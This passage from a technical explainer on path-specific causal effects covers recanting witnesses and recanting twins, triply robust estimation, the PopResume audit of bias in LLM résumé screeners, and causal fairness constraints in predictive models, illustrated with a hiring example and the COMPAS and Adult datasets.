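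The corresponding direct effect compares the two groups when both receive experience by lottery at the reference group's rate. It is 0.2848 − 0.4632 = −0.1784. The two effects sum to the total effect of −0.268 only because schooling and experience are equally strongly associated in the two groups. In general, their sum differs from the total effect, because every average in the comparison is calculated with experience assigned by lottery.

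In return, we can compute these effects even when there is a recanting witness, and without the multiple-worlds assumptions. A trial that randomized both group and experience could also measure them, if such a trial were possible.

### An effect through a mediator that affects nobody

Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be large even when group membership changes nobody's outcome by changing the mediator. We can adapt the counterexample to hiring:

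- In the reference group, everyone finishes school and gains experience, and the employer passes everyone regardless of experience.
- Half of all applicants would not finish school if they were in group 1, and would then gain no experience. The employer would reject them for their lack of schooling, whatever their experience.
- The other half would finish school and gain experience in either group. In group 1, the employer would pass them only if they had experience.

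Being in group 1 harms nobody through experience, because the applicants who lose experience would fail anyway and those who need it keep it. Suppose instead that members of group 1 receive experience by lottery. If everyone receives it, as in the reference group, the half who finished school pass. If only half receive it, as in group 1, the pass rate falls from 50% to 25%. The interventional effect through experience is therefore −25 percentage points. The lottery produces this effect by taking experience from people who need it and giving it to people who can't use it. In Miles's construction, the effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

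Miles proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero if the mediator transmits no effect for anyone, and should have the right sign if the effect through the mediator never raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. Natural indirect effects meet both requirements. When group affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, interventional effects can fail both. Drawing experience only from people with the same actual schooling does not fix this. Matching instead on the schooling the applicant would have had in the group that supplies the draw gives the natural effect, which we can't compute.

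VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case in 2017 and wrote that it would "only be in extremely unusual settings" that it arises. Group would have to affect the mediator in one set of people, and the mediator would have to affect the outcome in a completely different set. Miles replies that researchers who rule out such settings should state that as an assumption. Even then, a non-zero interventional effect would show only that group affects the outcome through the mediator for someone, and its sign could still be wrong. Stronger assumptions, such as no interaction between schooling and experience, restore both properties, but they also identify the natural effect, which removes the need for a substitute.

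Complete separation between the two sets of people is probably rare, but partial separation is enough to distort the size of the effect. In the main hiring example, the natural effect through experience lies between −0.080 and −0.032, so the interventional effect of −0.0896 is larger in magnitude than the natural effect can be.

### Sending a value along one path

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) builds on the philosophical view that causation is the transfer of information. Its method changes the values sent along the arrows and leaves the variables themselves unchanged. For a chosen path, it creates a second copy of each variable after A, with fresh random influences. The copies receive the chosen value of A along the path and the person's actual values along every other arrow. For A→L→Y, the employer sees a newly drawn level of schooling,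 while the applicant keeps their actual group and experience.

The copy of schooling shares no background causes with the original, so we never need the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1). Gong and Zhu's π-formula multiplies ordinary conditional probabilities, as the edge g-formula does. It gives an answer for any single path when the graph has no hidden common causes, even with a recanting witness.

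Suppose the employer sees schooling drawn from the reference group's distribution on applications from group 1. The mean score is then 0.2568, compared with 0.1952 if the schooling is drawn from group 1's own distribution. The difference, 0.0616, measures the benefit of showing the employer better schooling when the schooling shown is unrelated to the applicant's experience. The gain of 0.033 over the actual mean of 0.224 is a worse measure, because drawing schooling from group 1's own distribution lowers the mean without changing the value of A along any path. A résumé experiment could come close to measuring the 0.0616 difference by printing randomly drawn schooling on real applications.

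Without data on the witness, the effect only seems computable, because the witness is then a hidden common cause. This is why, under the standard theory, measuring the witness can appear to make a computable effect uncomputable, which Gong and Zhu find odd because more information ought to help.

### Recanting twins

*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2022) builds a full decomposition of the total effect from similar random draws. *Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further and calls the draws recanting twins, a name Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen suggested in conversation. A recanting twin, written T(0) or T(1), is a random draw from the distribution of the witness under that value of A, among people with the same background characteristics. T(0) has the same distribution as L(0), but it is unrelated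 to the applicant's own schooling.

For each blocked path, the applicant's own schooling keeps one of its two roles and the twin takes the other. The twin appears in both of the averages we compare. With A→Y and A→M already carrying group 1's value, the comparisons are:

- **A→L→Y:** from Y(1, L(0), M(1, T(0))) to Y(1, L(1), M(1, T(0)))
- **A→L→M→Y:** from Y(1, T(1), M(1, L(0))) to Y(1, T(1), M(1, L(1)))

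In the comparison for A→L→Y, the share of applicants with experience stays at 44%, while the share who finished school falls from 60% to 40%. The mean score falls from 0.2872 to 0.2208, an effect of −0.0664. For A→L→M→Y, the share the employer sees as having finished school stays at 40%, while the share with experience falls from 44% to 36%. The mean score falls from 0.2208 to 0.1952, an effect of −0.0256. Díaz switches the paths in a different order but notes that the order is arbitrary.

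The paths A→Y and A→M→Y have no recanting witness, so they keep their ordinary effects. The total effect then has five parts, one for each of the four paths plus a remainder. The remainder arises because the average changes when the twin is introduced at the start of the sequence and again when it is removed at the end. In the hiring example, both changes are 0.0288 in size and cancel, so the remainder is zero. If 80% of the reference group had finished school, the remainder would be +0.0096.

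Miles called it an essential open question whether any measure could satisfy the two requirements when there is a recanting witness. Díaz proves that twin effects satisfy them for individual paths. If a path transmits no effect for anyone, its twin effect is zero, and if it moves everyone's outcome in the same direction, its twin effect has the matching sign.

These effects do not describe the result of any policy. Díaz calls related measures descriptive rather than prescriptive because they show how strongly the outcome depends on a path without indicating what action to take. Vo and colleagues offer an experimental interpretation for cases where the attribute and the witness each have components that someone could change separately. For schooling, one component would have to affect only the employer's judgment and another only the applicant's experience.

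Díaz applied a version of the method based on covariances to a 2017 survey of 804 students at two Swiss institutions. The question was why men and women expected different wages three years after graduation. The witness was the study program, and the mediator was whether a student planned to work full time or continue studying. The outcome was expected monthly pay on a scale from 0 to 16. The results were:

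| Part | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| total causal covariance | 0.330 | 0.240 to 0.421 |
| direct | 0.302 | 0.205 to 0.398 |
| through study program only | 0.021 | −0.285 to 0.327 |
| through study program, then plans | 0.003 | −0.004 to 0.010 |
| through plans only | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.010 |
| remainder | 0.001 | −0.332 to 0.335 |

Díaz concludes that most of gender's influence on expected wages bypasses both study program and plans. The estimate for the direct path supports this conclusion, but that path has no recanting witness, so estimating it did not require a twin. The interval for the path through study program alone is so wide that the effect could be almost as large as the total effect, in either direction. The interval was also wide when Díaz reanalyzed an experiment on how news stories affect attitudes to immigration. The total effect was 0.087, but the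 interval for the path through perceived harm alone ran from −0.271 to 0.281.

### How well twin effects match the blocked effects

Even with unlimited data, a twin effect can differ from the blocked effect it replaces. The hiring example shows by how much:

| Measure | A→L→Y | A→L→M→Y |
|---|---|---|
| blocked effect, possible range | −0.124 to −0.076 | −0.016 to +0.032 |
| one random draw | −0.0952 | +0.0032 |
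| recanting twins | −0.0664 | −0.0256 |

Both twin effects lie outside the possible range. The twin effect along A→L→M→Y has the right sign only if L(0) and L(1) have a correlation above about 0.11. The ranking is also misleading, because the twin effect along A→L→Y is smaller than the −0.076 along A→M→Y, whereas the blocked effect is at least that large however L(0) and L(1) are paired.

Le and colleagues prove that the two kinds of effect are equal under either of the linear models discussed earlier, the one without an interaction between the witness and the mediator or the one in which group changes everyone's witness by the same amount. But those models already identify the original effects, so analysts who accept them would not need the twins.

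To see what happens otherwise, Le and colleagues simulated eight combinations of binary and continuous variables, with 320 sets of parameter values for each. They counted how often the four paths ranked differently by twin effect than by original effect. According to their summary, the rankings differed in 15% to 56% of settings, although the detailed results include one scenario at 59.7%. The twin and original effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of settings. When the witness and outcome were binary and the mediator was continuous, effects with opposite signs usually differed by less than 0.05.

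Disagreement became more common as the correlation between L(0) and L(1) became more negative. Half of the simulated settings used a negative correlation, meaning that people who would get more schooling in one group would tend to get less in the other. An analyst can't check this correlation, but a negative one seems unlikely for schooling, since ability and family money would help a person in either group. The percentages therefore show that disagreement is possible under many conditions, but not how often it would occur in real studies.

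The size of the remainder does not reliably show whether twin effects can be read as the original ones. The remainder is zero when the witness does not confound the mediator and the outcome, and Vo and colleagues propose testing whether it differs from zero. If the test finds no difference, they suggest, it may be appropriate to read twin effects as the original ones. But in the hiring example the remainder is exactly zero and both twin effects are wrong, so more data would not help the test detect the error. In Le and colleagues' simulations, too, the size of the remainder did not predict disagreements in sign or ranking.

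For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also give an upper limit on the difference between a twin effect and the original effect. In the hiring example, this limit is 0.75 for each path, which is too large to be useful. The range in the table already shows that the difference is at most 0.058. An analyst interested in the original effect would do better to report that range.

### Closing a gap without changing anyone's group

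Another approach is to estimate how large the gap would be if people in the two groups had the same experience, without changing their group membership or tracing paths from it. VanderWeele and Robinson used this reasoning to interpret race in regressions. As Miles recounts, Jackson and VanderWeele (2018) connected it to the Kitagawa–Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which economists use to study discrimination, and set out when that decomposition has a causal meaning.

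The analyst still has to measure the common causes of experience and the score, which in the hiring example means schooling. But schooling is no longer a recanting witness, because nobody's group changes and each applicant has only one level of schooling. So the calculation doesn't need the multiple-worlds assumptions either.

The question does need a precise description of the change. Lundberg's gap-closing estimand makes this explicit: it is the gap that would remain if we assigned a treatment to people by a stated rule. The hiring example gives a different answer for each rule:

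| Rule for assigning experience | Reference group's mean | Group 1's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.492 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| group 1 gets the reference group's rate at each level of schooling | 0.492 | 0.288 | 0.204 |
| group 1 gets the reference group's overall rate, by lottery | 0.492 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| everyone gets experience | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| nobody gets experience | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.140 |

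Taking experience away from everyone closes the gap most, but it leaves both groups worse off. Matching rates at each level of schooling closes slightly more of the gap than the lottery, although it gives experience to fewer members of group 1 (56% compared with 64%). The lottery closes less of the gap because it assigns experience without regard to schooling, and experience benefits applicants more if they finished school.

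The choice between these rules is partly ethical. Miles describes a refinement by Jackson (2020) that separates acceptable sources of group differences from unacceptable ones. If schooling is a fair reason for differences in experience, we can equalize experience just among applicants with equal schooling. But if the schooling gap is itself unjust, matching on schooling would build that injustice into the target.

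Yu and Elwert's nonparametric decomposition separates the ways in which a treatment such as experience can contribute to a gap. For our example, the four parts are:

- **Baseline, 0.140.** This gap would remain if nobody had experience.
- **Prevalence, 0.0896.** Fewer members of group 1 have experience. The difference of 28 percentage points is multiplied by the average benefit of experience in group 1, which is 0.32.
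- **Effect, 0.0384.** Experience benefits members of group 1 less on average, because fewer of them finished school.
- **Selection, 0.** Experience could go disproportionately to the people who benefit most from it in one group but not in the other. Here it does so equally in both.

The parts sum to 0.268. The prevalence part is the same size as the interventional indirect effect, but it does not imply that group membership changed anyone's experience. The decomposition also explains why the lottery closes the gap by only 0.0608. Giving group 1 the reference group's overall rate removes the prevalence part of 0.0896 but creates a selection part of 0.0288, because experience in group 1 no longer goes mainly to those who can use it best.

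Researchers have used this general approach where it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* extends VanderWeele and Robinson's method to peer review at the US National Institutes of Health. The outcome is whether reviewers select a grant proposal for panel discussion, and the interventions change factors between the lead researcher's race and that decision.

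## How are path effects estimated, and what have they shown?

The hiring calculations so far treated every rate as known. In practice, an analyst has only a sample, often with many background characteristics and mediators that can each take many values. If age, region and exact years of experience all matter, most combinations of them will contain one applicant or none. The analyst then must estimate the rates with statistical models, and errors in those models carry over into the estimated effects.

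### The plug-in estimator

Suppose we want the mean of Y(1, M(0)), which we need for the natural direct and indirect effects. Here M stands for schooling and experience together, and C for the measured background characteristics. Three models are useful:

- The outcome model, μ(m, c), predicts the score of a group 1 applicant with mediators m and background c.
- The mediator model gives the probability of each value of M in each group, given C.
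- The group model gives the probability of belonging to each group, given C.

The plug-in estimator uses the first two. For each background c, it averages the predicted scores over the mediator values found in the reference group:

η(c) = Σ μ(m, c) × P(M = m | A = 0, C = c).

It then averages η(C) over all applicants. This is the edge g-formula with fitted models in place of the true probabilities.

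Errors in the models bias the estimate. Suppose the outcome model in the hiring example omits experience. It predicts 0.50 for members of group 1 who finished school and 0.04 for those who did not, which are the correct averages for that group. But people in the reference group have more experience at each level of schooling, so the plug-in estimate of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.316 is below the true mean of 0.392. The estimated direct effect is then −0.176 instead of −0.100, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

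### Two corrections

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, derived an estimator that corrects the plug-in with the data it ignores. It comes from the efficient influence function, which describes how much each person's record moves the estimate in a large sample. The estimate is the average, over all applicants, of the sum of three terms:

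1. [1(A=1) / P(A=1 | C)] × [P(M | A=0, C) / P(M | A=1, C)] × [Y − μ(M, C)]
2. [1(A=0) / P(A=0 | C)] × [μ(M, C) − η(C)]
3. η(C)

The symbol 1(A=1) equals 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and 1(A=0) does the reverse. To estimate the mean of Y(a′, M(a)) for other values, replace 1 with a′ and 0 with a in the conditions on A. (The preprint by Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen swaps the two values between its definition and its formula.)

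The third term is the plug-in estimate. The first term corrects the outcome model by comparing its predictions with the actual scores of group 1. It gives more weight to applicants whose mediators are more common in the reference group than in group 1. In the example, members of group 1 with both schooling and experience score 0.70 on average, 0.20 above the prediction. They make up 24% of group 1 but 48% of the reference group, so their errors count double. Across all four combinations of schooling and experience, the weighted errors average +0.076, which raises the estimate from 0.316 to the correct 0.392.

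The second term corrects the mediator model by comparing the average prediction for reference group members' actual mediator values with the average that the mediator model implies.

The estimator is triply robust, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows if any two of the three models are right:

- If the outcome and mediator models are right, the errors in the first two terms average zero within each background. Wrong weights from the group model do no harm, and the plug-in estimate is correct.
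- If the outcome and group models are right, the first term still averages zero. The second adds the correct average of μ(M, C) and subtracts the faulty η(C), which cancels the third.
- If the mediator and group models are right, the first term adds a correctly weighted average of actual scores. It also subtracts the same average of the faulty predictions, which cancels the third term. The second averages zero.

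If two of the three models are wrong, the estimate is generally biased. This robustness also protects only against errors in the models, so a hidden common cause of experience and the score would bias the estimated effect even if all three models fitted perfectly.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested the triply robust estimator on 1,000 simulated samples of 600 people each. When the outcome model wrongly left out an interaction between treatment and mediator, the plug-in estimate of the direct effect was off by −0.500 on average, and the triply robust estimate by 0.004. With samples of 1,000 people, the plug-in estimate was still off by −0.484.

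They also reanalyzed a trial of job-search workshops, with confidence in looking for work as the mediator and depressive symptoms as the outcome:

| Estimator | Direct effect (standard error) | Indirect effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| plug-in | −0.031 (0.012) | −0.016 (0.037) |
| reweighted outcomes, no outcome model | +0.028 (0.047) | −0.075 (0.043) |
| triply robust | −0.041 (0.022) | −0.007 (0.022) |

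The trial assigned people at random, so the group model could not be wrong. The differences between the estimates must come from the other two models or from chance. An analyst who used only the plug-in estimator would have reported a clear direct benefit, but the triply robust estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

### More mediators and machine learning

*Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) extends the method to any number of mediators in a known causal order. With K mediators, one version uses K + 2 models and tolerates an error in any one of them. In the hiring example, with schooling and experience modeled separately, at least three of the four models must be right. Zhou cautions that using more models does not make an estimator safer, because there are also more models to get wrong.

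Modeling a mediator can be hard when it is continuous or has many parts. Zhou's second version uses Bayes' rule to turn the ratio of mediator probabilities into a ratio of odds of group membership, so the analyst predicts a person's group from their mediators and background instead of modeling the mediators. This version has a different robustness condition because it uses a different set of models.

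The same construction makes machine learning practical. Flexible methods can find interactions that an analyst would miss, but their errors usually shrink slowly as the sample grows. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, show that the remaining bias is a sum of terms, each the product of a prediction error and a weight error. If both errors are around 0.1, their product is around 0.01. If both shrink with the fourth root of the sample size, the bias shrinks with the square root, as fast as the error in an ordinary sample average.

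Analysts combine this with cross-fitting. They divide the records into, say, five parts, fit the models on four, apply them to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This prevents a model from being applied to records it has fitted too closely. The weights still divide by estimated probabilities, so when some of these are close to zero, a few people can dominate the result. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the weights by their average, since the true weights average 1.

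They used the method to study pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. This error could delay treatment for a patient whose oxygen is dangerously low. Using two large databases of intensive care patients, they estimated the effect of race on invasive ventilation through oxygen measurements, excluding paths through other measurements taken after admission. The effect on whether patients received ventilation was minimal, contrary to earlier work, while the effect on its duration was more pronounced and differed between the databases.

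The mediator in this study includes the oximeter reading, the more accurate blood test, and the difference between them. A racial difference in patients' actual oxygen levels could therefore count toward the effect, even if the device made no errors.

### An audit of AI résumé screeners

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published the PopResume audit, which uses estimators of this kind. Real résumé collections usually omit applicants' race and sex. Earlier audits therefore inserted names or other demographic details into existing résumés, but this breaks the natural link between group and qualifications, so those audits can't measure the paths through qualifications.

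PopResume instead contains 60,884 synthetic résumés built from US population data. Yu and colleagues drew each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a Census Bureau survey, and predicted years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names by sex and age from Social Security records, and surnames by race from census tables. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers. The dataset covers 17,632 nurses, 16,188 schoolteachers, 13,370 software developers, 7,784 accountants and auditors, and 5,910 construction laborers.

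Each model received a job description and a résumé and returned a suitability score from 0 to 100. Four models read the résumés as text: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Four vision models read them as images, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant: Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite again. The results describe these models rather than the newer ones released since.

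Yu and colleagues divided the effects of sex (men compared with women) and race (white compared with non-white applicants) into three parts: a direct effect, an effect through qualifications (education and experience), and an effect through proxies (name and address). The size of the last two depends on which is switched first, so they averaged the two orders. Five occupations, three résumé formats, two attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases. They counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero:

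| Finding | Sex | Race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct effect, résumés without photos | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 49 of 80 |
| direct and indirect effects cancel | 4 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 6 of 120 |
| effect through qualifications only | 1 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 120 |
| effect through proxies only | 1 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 120 |
| effects through both qualifications and proxies | 27 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 53 of 120 |

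The categories overlap, since many cases in the last row also have a direct effect.

In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, the total effect of sex was close to zero (−0.03 points), so a comparison of average scores would have missed the larger effects along individual paths. The direct effect (−0.88) and the proxy effect (−0.78) favored women and nearly offset the qualification effect (+1.63), which favored men.

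The direct effects had no consistent direction. In the résumés without photos, 15 of the 26 direct effects of sex favored men and 11 favored women, while 13 of the 23 direct effects of race favored white applicants and 10 favored non-white applicants. Thirty-two of these 49 effects were smaller than one point. The largest was 5.5 points in favor of men, in Mistral's scores for teachers.

Yu and colleagues report that adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. The largest increase was in InternVL2's scoring of construction laborers, where the direct effect in favor of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. In their full results for sex, though, the direct effect grew in 12 of the 20 pairs and shrank in the other 8.

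The "only" categories are also less certain than they sound, because an interval that includes zero does not show that an effect is absent. For sex, Llama's scores for teachers fall in the "qualifications only" category, with a qualification effect of 0.83 points. But the interval for the proxy effect ran from −0.58 to 0.67, so that effect could be nearly as large.

### What counts as a proxy effect

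The proxy effect includes both the screener's reaction to a name or address and the effects of proxies on qualifications, which the causal graph behind the estimates allows. For example, someone's state may affect the schooling and jobs available to them, and the screener then rewards the resulting education and experience. Yu and colleagues count this path as a proxy effect, although the screener may be responding only to those qualifications.

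One reason for this choice is that it makes the split edge-consistent. The proxies occupy the same position as schooling in the hiring graph, and the qualifications occupy the same position as experience. Two paths begin with the arrow from group to proxies. One then goes directly to the score, the other goes through qualifications, and the choice keeps them together. If the analyst moved the second path into the qualification effect, the proxies would be a recanting witness and neither part could be computed.

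The drawback is that the computable split does not match the legal one. Part of the proxy effect may consist of differences in qualifications that an employer could defend, so a proxy effect alone does not establish that a screener penalizes names or places.

The order of the variables is also an assumption. People move to another state for college or work, so qualifications can affect addresses too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may influence each other, and give this as a reason for averaging over both orders. But both formulas place the proxies before the qualifications, so averaging them does not allow for qualifications affecting the proxies.

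The proxies are limited. PopResume lists only a state as the address, so the audit cannot detect a response to particular neighborhoods, which were the original concern in redlining. First names depend on sex and age but not race, which leaves out the distinctively Black first names used in many résumé experiments. The race results could therefore miss a strong reaction to such names.

### A direct effect that should be zero

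The 49 direct effects in résumés without photos are puzzling, because the screening model receives only the résumé. Under the rules that generate the résumés, sex and race can affect the text only through name, state, education and experience, all of which count as mediators. Two applicants with identical résumés therefore give the model identical input, whatever their recorded sex. Random variation in the model's answers is unrelated to sex, so the true direct effect must be zero.

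Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex or race from clues such as names and education, and use the inference when scoring. The models may well do this, but the effect would then pass through the name or the education, so it would not be direct under the audit's definitions.

A more likely source is how the estimator simplifies the mediators. Thousands of names are too many to model separately, so Yu and colleagues sort first names by gender (typically male, typically female or neutral) and by the age group they suggest. They sort surnames into Asian, Black, White and neutral, and reduce the states to four regions and seven levels of education to three. Differences within these categories can still affect the score, but the estimator can't attribute those effects to any mediator.

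Suppose a screener gives 60 points to applicants called Jordan and 50 to those called Taylor, and an analyst puts both names in the neutral category. If 70% of the men in this category are called Jordan but only 30% of the women are, the men average 57 points and the women 53. The estimator would report a direct effect of 4 points, although the screener responds only to the name.

Part of education's effect can be mistaken for a direct effect in the same way. The low education category includes both high school graduates and people with some college. If women in that category attended college more often than men did, and the screener rewards college attendance, the resulting difference will look like direct discrimination in favor of women, even though it comes from a qualification.

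Names also make it hard to separate the direct effect of sex from the proxy effect. The estimator has to compare men and women with the same type of name, but few men have typically female names. Small errors in these comparisons can push one effect up and the other down. In 19 of the 26 cases with a direct effect of sex, the estimated proxy effect had the opposite sign, which fits this pattern. For example, Gemini's text-based scores for accountants had a direct effect of +5.25 points in favor of men and a proxy effect of −6.21 in favor of women. The direct effect alone would suggest a large advantage for men, but the two effects add up to −0.96, which suggests a small advantage for women once we set qualifications aside.

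Adding the two effects helps with errors in handling names, but not with differences within the education categories. Repeating the analysis with finer categories would show how much of the direct effect comes from grouping, but Yu and colleagues report no such comparison. Errors in the fitted models could also contribute to the direct effect.

Yu and colleagues write that their method is hard to validate because nobody knows a screener's true bias. They propose building test models with a known bias along a chosen path and checking whether the estimates recover it. The résumés without photos already provide one such test, since the correct direct effect is zero. The estimates differed significantly from zero in 49 of 80 cases, whereas chance alone would produce about four.

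An auditor studying how an AI screener responds to names can avoid much of this estimation by running a résumé experiment on the screener itself. The auditor could then use PopResume's population data to find how often applicants in each group would face the screener's response to each name.

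## How are path effects used to make predictions fair?

An audit estimates how an existing screener responds to group membership. A developer can also use path effects when training a new model, to keep the effects judged unfair out of its predictions. The training data usually record past decisions or outcomes, and a model that predicts them accurately will reproduce any unfairness in them. In the hiring example, a model trained on the employer's past decisions would learn to subtract 0.1 from the score of every applicant in group 1.

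### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let Ŷ be the prediction and X everything else on the person's record. The definition requires that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every record x and every pair of groups a and a′. Both sides describe people who actually belong to group a and have record x. On the right, we imagine them in group a′, with whatever schooling and experience they would have had there.

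Leaving the attribute out of the model does not guarantee fair predictions. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car color alone will overcharge that group. To make its prices fair, the insurer has to use race as well as color. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both subtracts race's influence on color, which leaves only the influence of aggressiveness.

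The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect. The hiring records contain none, because group affects both schooling and experience. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels of assumptions:

- **Level 1** uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect.
- **Level 2** adds a hidden trait that influences the recorded variables but does not depend on the attribute. The analyst estimates the trait from each person's record and predicts from it.
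- **Level 3** writes each recorded variable as a function of its causes plus an error term. The error terms, which the analyst can calculate exactly, become the inputs.

They tried all three levels on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all these variables, so none could be used for level 1. For level 2, they assumed a hidden trait called knowledge. For level 3, they predicted exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex, and used the differences between the actual and predicted values.

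| Model | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| all variables | 0.873 |
| race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| level 3 | 0.918 |
| level 2 | 0.929 |

The fair models predict actual first-year grades slightly less accurately, but Kusner and colleagues consider those grades biased too. When they checked the two ordinary models for fairness, they assumed their own level 2 model was true. The experiment therefore illustrates the method but does not show that its predictions would be fair to real students.

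### Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every path from the attribute to the prediction. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, extend it to chosen paths with nested counterfactuals. Suppose we judge the direct path and A→M→Y unfair but accept both paths through schooling. For an applicant in group a, and given that applicant's actual record, the two predictions

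Ŷ(a′, L(a), M(a′, L(a))) and Ŷ(a, L(a), M(a, L(a)))

must then have the same distribution. The applicant keeps their own schooling, but the prediction must not change if they had gained experience, and applied, as a member of the other group.

This is a much stronger requirement than an average effect of zero, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out in the average. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme example in which half the population has a hidden trait, and a model accepts only group 1 members who have the trait and reference group members who don't. The average effect is zero, yet every person would get the opposite decision in the other group.

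Wu and colleagues, whose method for bounding blocked effects came up earlier, cover both kinds of requirement with one definition. The analyst chooses a set of paths π and a set of facts O about the people in question. The path-specific counterfactual effect is

Given O = o, the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 along π on the probability that Ŷ = y is P(Ŷ = y with A = 1 along π and A = 0 elsewhere | O = o) − P(Ŷ = y with A = 0 everywhere | O = o).

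A predictor is fair if this effect is zero, or smaller in size than a chosen tolerance. The choice of O and π gives most of the earlier definitions:

| Facts we condition on | Paths | Resulting definition |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | no total effect |
| none, or group only | direct, or through proxies | no direct or indirect discrimination on average |
| group and full record | all | counterfactual fairness |
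| group and true outcome | direct, or through proxies | equal counterfactual error rates |
| group and full record | through proxies | no indirect discrimination against an individual |

Their paper introduces the last of these.

The individual versions depend on how L(0) and L(1) are paired, even without a recanting witness. To check counterfactual fairness for an applicant in group 1 who did not finish school, we need the probability that this person would have finished if they had been in the reference group. Under the earlier bounds, that probability could be anywhere from one third to one.

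The same problem underlies a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, which only requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that an algorithm that satisfies parity needs only a trivial modification to satisfy counterfactual fairness too. They report that two simple parity-based methods beat three existing counterfactual methods on several datasets.

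Silva, a co-author of the original definition, replies with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and we replace each score with its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations. The results have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups. If it is 1, everyone would have the same standing in either group. If it is 0.5, people one standard deviation above average in their own group would, on average, be only half a standard deviation above average in the other. No experiment can reveal this correlation, so parity guarantees counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

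### Limiting the unfair effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser avoid assumptions about individuals by constraining an average effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the unfair paths and check that their joint effect is identified.
2. Set the smallest and largest effects to tolerate.
3. Choose an estimator of the effect, such as the plug-in or triply robust estimator.
4. Among the models whose estimated effect lies within those limits, choose the one that makes the observed data most probable.

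The result describes a fair world that is as close as possible to the real one. But new applicants come from the real world, and their records may already reflect unfair treatment. Nabi and Shpitser therefore predict only from characteristics whose distribution the constraint does not change, and average over everything else using the fair model. The characteristics they can use are group membership and background characteristics with the plug-in estimator, but only background characteristics with the triply robust estimator.

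This discards a lot of information. The hiring example has no background characteristics, so the plug-in version would give all members of a group the same prediction, whatever their schooling and experience. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss unavoidable, because ordinary predictions become discriminatory by using the information as effectively as possible.

They tested the method on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They treated the direct path from race as unfair and, for illustration, treated the path through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then required this odds ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

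| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| unconstrained | 67.8% |
| race left out | 64.0% |
| direct effect constrained | 66.4% |

The constraint reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, less than leaving race out altogether did. This is best read as a benchmark exercise, since it offers little guidance on what a court should use. The records show who was caught, and Kusner and colleagues point out that places with more police record more arrests even if people there break the law no more often. The same problem affects prior convictions, which the exercise treats as a fair input.

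Nabi and Shpitser also tried to assess the COMPAS tool. They did not have its formula, so they approximated its scores from prior convictions and demographic information other than race. They estimated a direct effect of 2.1 on the odds scale and called the tool severely discriminatory. But race cannot directly affect a score calculated only from prior convictions, age and gender when those variables are held fixed. Their analysis fixed the average outcome at each combination of these variables but let the outcome vary with race within each combination, so the 2.1 depends on more than the approximate formula.

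A second experiment used the Adult dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether someone's income exceeded $50,000. The unfair paths were the direct path from sex to income and every path whose first step is from sex to marital status. Without a constraint, the effect along these paths multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Limiting it to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam, who later used the same data, report that a classifier that learns nothing from its inputs is 74% accurate, so the constrained model had lost nearly all its practical value. Leaving sex out of the model kept accuracy at 82%, but sex could still affect its predictions through marital status.

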